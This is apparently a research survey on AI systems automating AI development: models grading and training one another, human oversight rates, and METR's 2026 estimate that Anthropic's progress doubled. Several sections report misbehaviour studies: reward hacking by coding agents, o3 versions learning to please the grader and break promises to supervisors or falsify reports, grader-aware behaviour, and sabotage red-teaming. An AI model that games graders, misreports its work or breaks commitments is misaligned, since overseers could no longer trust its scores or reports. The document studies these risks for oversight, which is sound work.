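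Other systems do update weights. *Harness-S* (2026) trains a model on cases where alternative scaffolding succeeded and the basic system failed, so that it learns to succeed without that help. It also describes SEAL, which learns from data it generates, and self-rewarding models, which score their own training. These systems change the weights of an existing model but do not design a successor. In Harness-S, the optimiser, the scaffolds and the component that checks answers stay fixed. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) concludes that, in existing studies, progress on research tasks has not yet led to sustained gains in research ability.

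There is one report of an AI model directly helping to build another of its company's models. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, saving researchers several weeks. The contribution does not appear in the 81-page system card. Even if OpenAI's claim is accurate, this is a case of faster execution, because researchers remained involved and Luna was smaller than Sol.

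### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose engineers list 20 choices in a model's architecture, with five options for each, and an AI system searches for the best combination. There are about 95 trillion combinations, so the engineers have not really chosen the design. If the AI finds a better design than engineers who search the same list with the same compute, it has shown that it searches better, but not that it is better at deciding what to vary, because people wrote the list. Evaluators could also test that second ability by having AI write its own list and comparing the best designs from each.

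An engineer might approve a design from an AI system without understanding it. A person would still have formally made the decision, and the work would still count as supervised on Anthropic's automation scale. The company can test whether the approval matters by slipping some designs it knows are bad into the review queue. If the engineer rejects these no more often than good ones, automatic approval would lead to equally good models, though the company may still need someone who can stop the project and be accountable for it.

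The third case, in which AI proposes a thousand ideas and a person picks one, is harder. If the true values of the ideas follow a normal distribution, the best of a thousand is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A person whose judgement has a correlation of 0.6 with the true values would pick an idea about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. If AI's own judgement had a correlation of 0.3, its pick would be about 1 standard deviation above the mean. The person's judgement would then account for almost half the gain, even though AI proposed all the ideas. Letting AI choose from the same thousand ideas, then carrying out both choices and comparing the results, would show whether the person still adds anything.

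### Whether gains on scored tasks carry over

Sceptics object that nearly all of AI's victories come from tasks that can be scored quickly and automatically, and that much research can't be scored this way. METR suspects that much AI research depends on sparser and more expensive feedback than most tests provide. John Thickstun told the Associated Press that years of experiments in using AI to train new AI systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

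AIDE² measures the problem more directly. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small pieces of code in isolation, then put the code into real training loops to see how much of the speedup remained. They counted a case as reward hacking when the measured score improved without the intended benefit. This happened in 55% of 38 cases for the starting agent, 39% for the staff's agent and 32% for the final one. The decline is encouraging, because nothing in the run rewarded it. Still, even the best agent's score was misleading in about a third of cases, on a task where the real benefit was fairly easy to check.

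Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the kind of work Claude does well. The company adds that AI may eventually acquire research taste, just as it learned to explain jokes.

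The reply is convincing for work that already has a trusted score, such as making training cheaper at fixed performance. If most improvements are like this, AI could produce most of the gain in new models while remaining a poor judge of open questions. The reply is less convincing for new abilities, where someone first has to decide what to measure. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. A company could find out by checking, for each improvement it adopted last year, whether a suitable score existed before the project began.

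AI reviewers might eventually supply the missing scores. If AI can recognise good research, companies could train it to produce good research. In the two shadow projects, AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human experts, and in self-review they never passed the agents' final drafts as good enough. But both projects produced bad papers, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

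### Observations that would mark the crossover

The strongest evidence would be a trial in which AI-only teams matched mixed teams on projects lasting several months, with equal budgets and each team choosing its own questions. Success on a few weeks of assigned work would not be enough, because agents have so far failed worst at deciding what to pursue and when to give up.

A successful ignition test across generations would be almost as informative, and would bear more directly on recursive self-improvement. One model would design the training of a second. The company would then have each of them design a third model and compare the results, using equal compute and enough repeated runs to rule out luck. It could afford this by using small models, but the result would matter much more if the better designs kept their advantage at frontier scale.

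Companies could look for an earlier sign, without setting up special teams, in the cases where researchers already overrule AI's suggestions about what to try next. On small projects, a company could decide at random whether to follow the researcher or the AI whenever they disagree, and then compare the results. As long as the researchers' choices do better, people are still contributing judgement that the AI lacks. If that advantage shrank to zero, first for single experiments and then for whole projects, AI would be close to designing its successors better than engineers do, even if people still officially made every decision.

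## Measuring how far AI systems train and grade one another

Engineers could make every design decision themselves and still leave most of the judgement in training to AI. In reinforcement learning, the scorer strongly influences how a model turns out, and the scorer is now often another model, or even the model being trained.

### How models came to grade training

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, replaced part of the human labour behind reward models, the scoring models that companies trained on human preferences. Anthropic wrote a short list of principles in plain English. A model answered a provocative request, criticised its own answer against one of the principles and rewrote it, and Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model read pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better. Anthropic used these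 picks instead of human labels to train the reward model on harmfulness, but still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

Researchers call such picks AI preference labels. A company can train a reward model on them or let the labelling model score answers directly during training, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). In some newer methods, the grader also writes its own principles for each task.

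In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University trained a language model using its own grades. The model wrote several answers to each question, graded them out of five and learned to prefer its best answer to its worst. Two rounds of this raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a public benchmark from about 10% to about 20%, as judged by another model.

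*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, a leading developer, trains its models partly by having them grade their own answers. The technical report covers a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek uses fixed rules or test cases where answers are easy to verify. For everything else, the model in training does the grading, replacing conventional reward models, which need many human labels. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's grading along with its answering. The company says this takes only a minimal set of human annotations.

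DeepSeek's grader works from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes the usual form. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults, and a model decides separately whether the answer meets each one. The score is then

*w*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>K</sub>*b*<sub>K</sub>,

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *b* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for advising urgent care and 3 for plain language, and take away 4 for an invented dose. An answer that advises urgent care in plain language but invents a dose would score 4.

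Models often write the rubrics too. A fixed rubric becomes less useful during training, because the model learns to meet every criterion and all its answers get the same score. *EvoRubrics* therefore trains a rubric writer alongside the model, so the criteria change as the answers improve.

AI also makes the material that models practise on. Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, another open-weight model, describes how models invented more than 20,000 software tools and wrote tasks that required them, with a rubric for each task. A model grader then kept only the attempts that met the rubric. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a system that studies an agent's failures and generates new tasks aimed at those weaknesses, so AI chooses what the next model will practise as well as grading its performance.

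One model can influence another's training without producing a visible score. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models, then combined their skills through on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes an answer, and the training algorithm pushes its choice of every token towards the one a teacher model would have made. Counting scores would therefore leave out this influence.

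Safety testing has also moved toward having AI models test and grade one another. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model plays a user and probes a second model over a long conversation, while a third scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic tried it on 14 frontier models with 111 starting scenarios. The results help a company decide what to fix in the next round of training, though they don't train a model directly.

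### Three meanings of "dominate"

The claim that AI systems dominate the judgement used in training could mean that models give most of the scores, that they write most of the standards, or that people rarely check and overturn a model's score. At one company, models could give 99% of the scores but write almost none of the standards.

*MatrixReward* (2026), an experiment in training a small model to write better, comes close to 100% on both measures. The model wrote eight answers to each of 2,560 prompts in each of three passes, 61,440 in total. A larger model from the same Qwen family scored them all. A DeepSeek model wrote three to five rubrics for each prompt after reading it and four sample answers.

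People still helped set the standards in this case, because the researchers wrote the instructions that told the DeepSeek model how to write a rubric. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* makes a similar point about medical graders, which learn their criteria from real medical records and conversations. Anyone reporting a figure for model-written standards therefore has to specify whether it covers the criteria themselves, the instructions for writing them, or the examples behind both.

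Counting the scores a grader gives can also misrepresent how much it affects training. The training algorithm in *MatrixReward* compares each answer's score with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. If all eight answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. A million scores could therefore leave the model unchanged, while a few thousand on harder prompts produce most of what it learns. Weighting each score by how much it changed the model would be more informative.

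Unit tests and other automatic checks need their own category because they grade a program without a model judging it. But if a model wrote the tests, the model still set the standard, so a company should record who or what wrote and applied each check.

The frequency of human checks matters at least as much as either share. Two laboratories could each score 10 million answers in a training run, taking 99% of the final scores from models and paying people to score the other 100,000 answers.

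| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores from models | 99% | 99% |
| What people score | 100,000 answers drawn at random, which a model has already scored | 100,000 poems, which no model scores |
| Model scores that people check | 1% | None |
| Model scores that people overturn | 3% of those checked | Unknown |

Laboratory A can estimate that about 297,000 of its remaining 9.9 million model-given scores are wrong. If the work covers 50 kinds of task in equal numbers, the laboratory also has 2,000 checks for each kind, enough to find, for example, that its grader is reliable on history but poor on law. Laboratory B spends as much on human labour and may have the same grader, but it cannot tell how often the grader is wrong or on which tasks.

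Laboratory A would need to check only about 2,000 scores, or 0.02% of its total, to estimate the overall error rate to within a percentage point. A low check rate is therefore not a problem in itself, provided that people choose the sample at random and grade the answers without seeing the model's score.

Reviewers who rarely disagree with a grader may be deferring to it. Planting wrong scores among those they review would reveal this, just as planting bad designs would for engineers who approve an AI's work. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and overturn 3% of the other scores, the grader's true error rate is closer to 5%.

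Companies can test the standards in the same way. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) took 200 sound rubrics from each of several benchmarks and had a model insert one plausible but harmful criterion into a copy of each. The researchers then measured how often another model picked the better rubric in each pair. A company could give the same test to the people who approve its rubrics.

| Question | Possible metric | What exists |
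|---|---|---|
| Who gives the scores? | Shares from models, people and automatic checks, weighted by effect on the model | Training logs should hold the data; *DeepSeek-V4* describes the method |
| Who writes the standards? | Share of rubric weight that a model wrote and no person edited or approved | Research papers often name the rubric writer, but there is no standard count |
| Would anyone notice a bad standard? | Share of planted harmful criteria that reviewers catch | *Rubrics on Trial* has a version for model reviewers |
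| How often do people check? | Share of model scores that people grade again, at random and blind | Anthropic has published a related count for agents' work |
| How often are the scores wrong? | Overturn rate, corrected with planted errors | Easy to collect, but not a standard disclosure |

The standards may be the hardest thing to get companies to disclose. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that the reward function, the rule that turns behaviour into a score, is often the part of a system that an outside reviewer cannot audit. A company that published its rubrics would show competitors what it trains for.

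### What people still check

People seem to do little of the checking, judging by Anthropic's figures for August 2026. Its automated monitoring flagged about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for a closer look and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people, IT之家 reports. This rate covers agents at work rather than scores in training, but it is a similar kind of measure to Laboratory A's check rate.

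The ratio alone doesn't show that oversight was inadequate, since most flags may have been trivial. A bigger limitation is that people reviewed the 50 highest-priority cases, which are a poor guide to the other 99,950. If the automated system wrongly dismissed 1% of those, it would make about 1,000 mistakes a week. A random sample of 300 dismissed transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these mistakes.

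In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a company needs and how much it achieves. The amount of human review is therefore not enough to judge oversight by. A company could review less without widening the gap if AI makes fewer errors than people did. But if AI produces far more work, or each decision matters more, the gap can widen even while people review as much as before.

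They propose several ways to measure the two sides of the gap. In a red-teaming exercise, a company instructs a model to sabotage research in a sealed copy of the company's systems and records how often its safeguards detect the sabotage. In a retrospective, the company counts the defects in a random sample of AI's code, analyses and training logs, and compares work that people reviewed closely with work they barely looked at. A company could also count real incidents of sabotage or concealment. The time logs and staff surveys that help measure automation would also show how much of AI's work people check.

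Chan and colleagues rate most of these as low to moderate in feasibility, because companies would have to build new tracking systems and agree on what counts as a defect or an incident. The results are also easier to interpret together. Reported incidents could fall because models behave better or because safeguards miss more, and red-teaming results would help to show which. But red-teaming is an imperfect guide, since a model told to misbehave may not act like one that misbehaves unprompted.

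Public software projects are one of the few sources of data on how review changes as AI writes more code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* analyses between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter from 224 organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate where there were signs of AI use, and to 46% elsewhere.

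Together, these figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. The calculation is rough because it multiplies a median by an average. A simpler metric would have missed this shift, since about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use still had a formal review by another person, the same share as in 2024. Review was almost as common for AI-assisted changes, but it fell below 30% for accounts that submit code in bulk. Company code may show a different pattern, and the method detects only some uses of AI.

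Review can also become a formality. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he hardly looks at raw code any more, according to the same paper. The paper proposes comprehension audits to test understanding directly. Independent auditors with long-term access to a company would pick a piece of research, such as a change to the training recipe, study it, and then call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results mean. They could use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers.

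The standard is collective, so at least one person in the room must understand each important aspect of the work. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the field as a whole often can't. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. Individuals face no penalty, but after a fail the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, including for internal use, until its staff understand what they had missed.

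Auditors examining machine evaluation could ask a team what its grader rewards, who wrote the grader's rubric, and how the team knows that high scores go to good answers. A team that had accepted a model-written rubric without reading it would struggle to answer.

If a share *f* of a company's projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

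If *f* is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If *f* is 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits, which may be more than a small team could manage in a quarter. A clean record is also limited evidence, because 17 passes in a row would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 16%. No company has tried the audits yet, the grading standards are untested, and few people outside the companies have the expertise to conduct the audits.

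### Bias, shared errors and inherited traits

Systematic errors by model graders are a larger worry than occasional random ones, which would matter little. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that model graders respond to an answer's length and its position in a list, and that they can favour their own writing.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether language models prefer their own writing. Models compared their own summaries of news articles with summaries by people and other models. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries about 74% of the time without special training. The researchers then trained two weaker models to recognise their own summaries, and the better a model became at this, the more it favoured them. Higher quality could explain why a model prefers its own summaries,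 but not why that preference grew with training in recognition.

The bias extends to similar models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how often pairs of models made the same mistakes. Graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy.

This makes the design of *MatrixReward* risky. The same grader scored the training and the final benchmarks, and it came from the same family as the model it was grading. If that grader gives higher scores to long answers, the model will learn to write long answers and its benchmark scores will rise. Using the same grader for every method makes the ranking fairer, but a method that exploits the grader's biases would still have an advantage.

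*Rubricon* (2026) has a better design. It trained a model on 1,204 health questions with model-written rubrics, then tested it on 500 others with expert-written rubrics. The expert rubrics give the test some independence, but the same Gemini model applied the rubrics in both training and testing, so any consistent error in how it grades medical answers could inflate both results. Using a different grader for the test, or adding a few hundred human grades, would fix this at little cost.

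A second model is a less effective check on the first when the two make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would agree 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

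Suppose two graders each let through 10% of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of bad answers get past both. If the second grader also lets through half of the bad answers the first one missed, 5% get past both. A company that reported "two independent AI reviews" could have five times as many undetected errors as the phrase implies.

Traits can also pass from one model to another through generated data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that could refer to the trait and trained a second model on the lists. The second model chose owls more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12% before the training. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models.

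Filtering by content is therefore not enough when teacher and student have the same origin, as is presumably the case when a company distils its own specialists into one model, as DeepSeek did. There is no evidence that DeepSeek passed on an unwanted trait in this way. DeepSeek does filter mass-produced machine text out of its pretraining data, but it does so because models that learn from too much of it can get worse over generations.

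### What model graders do better

Training at today's scale would hardly be possible with human graders alone. At five minutes per answer, one person would need over 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, to score the 61,440 answers in *MatrixReward*, a small experiment. Model graders can score that many answers while the training runs.

AI graders can be more consistent than people. Two committees of experts at the NeurIPS conference disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. A model with fixed settings and a clear rubric will usually give the same answer similar scores on different days.

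But consistency helps less in training than in an examination. When human graders make unrelated mistakes, many of the mistakes cancel out over thousands of answers. If a model grader always overrates confident answers, its mistakes don't cancel out, and reinforcement learning will train the model to sound more confident. A slightly noisier grader with unrelated errors could well produce a better model.

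Some evidence suggests that model-written standards can match human ones. *Writer-R1* (2026) trained a small model to write rubrics, using 19,000 examples from a larger model. Three other models then revised their writing to fit either these rubrics or human-curated ones. The newest of the three scored 0.864 with the model-written rubrics, 0.026 higher than with the human-curated ones. The oldest scored the same with both. The gains are small, and the human-curated rubrics were better at keeping the writing to the right length, but the experiment does not support the idea that rubrics must come from people to be useful.

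Self-grading can also improve during training. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent judged which of its own steps had gone wrong, and its accuracy rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps. Accuracy meant agreement with GPT-5.5, so any mistakes the two models share would count as correct. *StraTA* also gave self-judgement only a small weight and based most of the reward on the task's outcome, which is probably a large part of why the method worked.

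The best alternative to a model's opinion is a check that requires no judgement, such as a unit test or a proof checker, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. If most of a model's training came from such checks, it would be misleading to say that AI judgement dominated it. But someone still has to decide what to check. Tests can be too weak, and a valid proof can be of the wrong theorem. *Autonomous Research Agents* gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for accurately reporting the contents of an out-of-date database.

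*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* tries to bring some of this rigour to work that has no simple test. Its grader checks an agent's claims about its work against the files the agent left behind and the record of its actions before applying the rubric. A person auditing the grade can look at the same evidence.

### Learning to please the grader

A model can learn to do good work or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards good work, an outside observer can't tell which it has learned. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) found a way to distinguish the two by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed to match.

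Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that favours one style of code and users who favour another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy's code shifts towards the style its own grader favours, the model is following the grader over the users. The documents never described how AI models behave, since such descriptions would have given the copies something to imitate.

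The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It identified the right target in nearly every test. The exceptions were three of the four kinds of coding task, in which the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, though this rise was clear on only two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two. The results changed much less between versions when the documents set users against leadership, or either against European law, so the rise did not simply come from later versions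 absorbing documents better.

The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could finish the job only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
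|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing barely changed its behaviour, but learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the lying. This suggests that the model had already been acting as though the grader rewarded finishing. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

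Training that rewards cheating makes models shift further towards a grader's preference. On one coding style, an open-weight OpenAI model shifted by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests shifted by 86. In the same comparison, the shift was 2 points for Kimi K2.5 and 15 for a version trained to cheat.

These experiments cover only coding tasks and a few tests of honesty, and o3 is well behind today's models. OpenAI took the versions from a run without safety training, so they were not the o3 that customers used. But Højmark and colleagues cite signs of the same behavior in newer models. Anthropic, for example, monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training and found traces of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

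Going back to human graders would not solve the problem, because a model can learn to please people too. Automatic checks would not solve it either, because coding tasks often have them already and the habit grew there anyway. The danger is greater when models also run the safety tests. A model that behaves well because it believes a grader is watching would score well in both training and testing, and people who saw only the scores could not distinguish it from a model that behaves well regardless.

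Companies could repeat the paired-document test on several versions of a model from each training run and publish how far the model's behaviour follows the grader. The test costs far less than a full training run, and a growing difference would be a warning that a company's own scores are becoming weaker evidence about its models.

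## Finding the cause of faster progress at Anthropic in 2026

Scores can rise faster for several reasons, and the scores alone don't show which. A company might be using more computing power, hiring more researchers, training on better data or tuning its models to the benchmarks. AI might also be making its researchers faster. Working out how much each contributed is the problem of attribution. Anthropic is the best-studied case, because METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining the company's internal data.

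| Possible cause | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| More training compute | Training runs grow faster than before, while progress at fixed compute stays on its old trend |
| More or better researchers | Hiring speeds up first, and the teams that gained most people improve most |
| Better data or a new training method | The speed-up starts when the company adopts the method, and other companies speed up when they adopt it |
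| Tuning to benchmarks | The gain shrinks on new tests that nobody could have trained for |
| AI assistance | Progress picks up after researchers get a stronger internal model, and again after the next one |

Chips and staff were already growing during any baseline period, so they can explain an acceleration only if they grew faster than before. With the growth rates from MacAskill and Moorhouse, training compute would have to grow about 180-fold a year, instead of 4.5-fold, to double the pace of overall progress by itself. If hiring alone caused the doubling, and labour and experiment compute mattered equally, the company would need about seven times as many researchers as its old trend implied. A 1.4-fold acceleration would require compute to grow 20-fold a year, or about three times as many researchers as the trend implied.

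The causes also interact, so their shares need not add up to 100%. Suppose extra hiring alone would make progress 1.2 times as fast, AI alone 1.5 times as fast, and the two together twice as fast. Removing the AI would eliminate 80% of the acceleration and removing the extra hiring would eliminate 50%, so researchers could be right to credit either one. Some causes are also hard to classify. If AI writes thousands of practice tasks for the next model, the gain comes from both better data and AI assistance.

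### How METR investigated

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that Anthropic invited the researchers and that METR runs on donations.

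Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and the date each model became available to most employees, which let METR place them on the same timeline as released models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more access than METR had expected. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores and could not test those models on tasks of its own choosing. METR alone decided on the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public.

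### How much faster Anthropic's models improved

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that a program or a language model can grade. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised the team.

The main measurement comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on benchmark results. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (dprkay, 2026), puts the new rate at about 29 points a year, which implies that the old rate was about 15.

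That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on how task difficulty is distributed. The harder a benchmark's last few questions are compared with the rest, the more capability a model must gain to go from 80% to 90%. Under different assumptions about difficulty, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right. METR's overall figure of about 2 also draws on other evidence.

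The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. The first is that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were. If so, progress before October 2025 was faster than it looked, the later speed-up was smaller, and 1.4 is closer to the truth.

The second reading is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If competitors train heavily for the newest benchmarks, the index will underrate the difficulty of those benchmarks and give Anthropic too few points for its recent gains on them. The 1.9 would then be the better estimate. Anthropic could test the first reading by running its older models on more benchmarks. An outside organisation could test the second by giving every company's models a new set of private tasks.

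METR also had to decide whether the trend had become steeper or had only jumped once. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of released models are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the rate of progress. That explanation is hard to defend for the unreleased models, because their scores kept rising after the jump. Including the recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

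A jump and a steeper slope could both have happened. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the steeper slope began ten weeks later. These are rough fits to a few points with large error bars, but they show that an analyst who allows for a jump can accept that progress accelerated and still estimate the speedup at well below a factor of 2. Anthropic also progressed rather slowly for a while before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

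### Why METR credits AI with most of the speed-up

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic had shown it the figures for training compute, and a change large enough to explain a doubling would be hard to miss. This finding doesn't rule out extra chips for experiments as a cause. dprkay points out that it may apply only to the steeper slope, so an unusually large training run could still have caused a jump at Mythos.

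The staff METR interviewed had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, one named hiring as the main cause and a second ranked it among the top two. Another favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

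METR gave little weight to the staff's own estimates of their productivity, which it called very loose evidence. The estimates averaged a 12-fold speed-up and came from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also found that a more formal company survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

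METR concluded that AI probably causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. This is a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence. Cotra says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI.

The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If progress is now twice as fast as in the baseline period, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, or 40% of the current pace, and without AI progress would still be about 1.2 times as fast as the baseline. If progress is actually only 1.4 times as fast, the same 80% means that AI has added about a third of the baseline pace.

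METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's own index of automation is consistent with this view, because it shows Claude still leading less than 1% of research and development in February 2026, months later. Claude could, however, already have been speeding up coding in late 2025.

The best rival explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that its pseudonymous author has continued since METR's report. nostalgebraist argues that the industry's speed-up in 2024 was really a speed-up at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models that year. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, a change visible even in Epoch AI's public index. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same amount. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have made the same gain from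 large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

METR's account is consistent with much of this. A new training method could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could have sustained it after the easy gains from the method ran out. But if the slope has been roughly constant since October 2025, the method's effect must have faded about as fast as AI's effect grew. That is possible, but the coincidence would need explaining. If the slope has been rising instead, there is no coincidence to explain. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

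OpenAI offers a further test because its researchers also have strong coding agents. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's internal data from November should count against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of coding tools had risen about tenfold since July and lines of code per contributor about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This weakens the inference from heavy AI use to faster research, although researchers could speed up progress by choosing better experiments without running more. A more informative test would be whether progress in OpenAI's models has sped up a second time, as it should have if AI assistance is now the main cause of faster progress and OpenAI's agents are nearly as good as Anthropic's.

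The explanations predict different trends for 2027. If the cause is a delayed gain from reinforcement learning, the trend line should stay straight for a while, then become less steep. If the cause is AI assistance, the line should steepen as internal models improve, unless something else limits research. Neither pattern would show clearly within a few months, because better tools take time to affect a finished model. dprkay guesses that this delay is three to six months longer for pretraining methods than for post-training.

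### What the redactions do to the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

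According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say by how much. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasons for the redactions, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

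An outsider can still learn something from METR's judgement. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is the main cause. If METR would name AI 80% of the time when it is the main cause and 30% of the time when it is not, METR's conclusion should raise that person's confidence to about 73%. Reading the evidence could have raised it to 95% or lowered it to 20%. But much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so experts might still have disagreed if all of it had been published.

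The redactions make some conclusions harder to check than others. Outsiders can compare the trend with public benchmark scores, and METR was able to publish its graph of AECI. Outsiders have little evidence for checking the 80% figure. METR also says it saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out.

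### How researchers and critics responded

Cotra calls the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years, though she did not see the unredacted version. She infers a roughly tenfold labour uplift from it and worries that this could compound as the models improve, which on the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. She also takes the report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that the company's July models had plausibly passed an early-warning threshold.

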